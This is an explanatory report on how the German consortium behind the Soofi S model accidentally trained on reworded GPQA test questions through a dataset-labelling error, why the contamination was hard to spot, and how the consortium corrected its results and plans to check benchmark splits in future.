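The consortium's software included GPQA's test questions because it chose data by label. Many benchmarks have separate training and test portions, but GPQA has only test questions, which the site that hosts them labels "train" by default. A wider check found the same kind of error for TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. Droste and colleagues had not reported scores on those three benchmarks, but disclosed the error so that others would not mistake high scores on them for ability.

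The consortium had seen no warning sign during training. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for the second training phase, and the model's GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually during that phase, from 32.3% to 43.4%. This gain of 11.1 points was between the model's gains on the science and mathematics part of MMLU (9.0 points) and on HumanEval (18.3 points). A developer who relied on sudden jumps in scores would have missed the contamination.

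An outsider without the training data would also have struggled to detect the contamination, because rewording weakens methods that look for the original text and the score looked plausible. The Decoder's original article, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), reported that Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, and attributed the lead to the new data mixture. The leaked questions may explain part of that lead, but the consortium has not reported a training run without them, so their effect on the score is unknown.

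The consortium removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared, and released a corrected dataset. The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the model's results on private test questions. This is useful evidence about the other scores, although Ellamind is not an independent auditor.

The error came from trusting the labels on the benchmark's portions, so for future models the consortium will check each benchmark's portions against the original publication. It will also search the final training data for n-grams from its tests. That search alone would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions, because they were reworded and some were in German.
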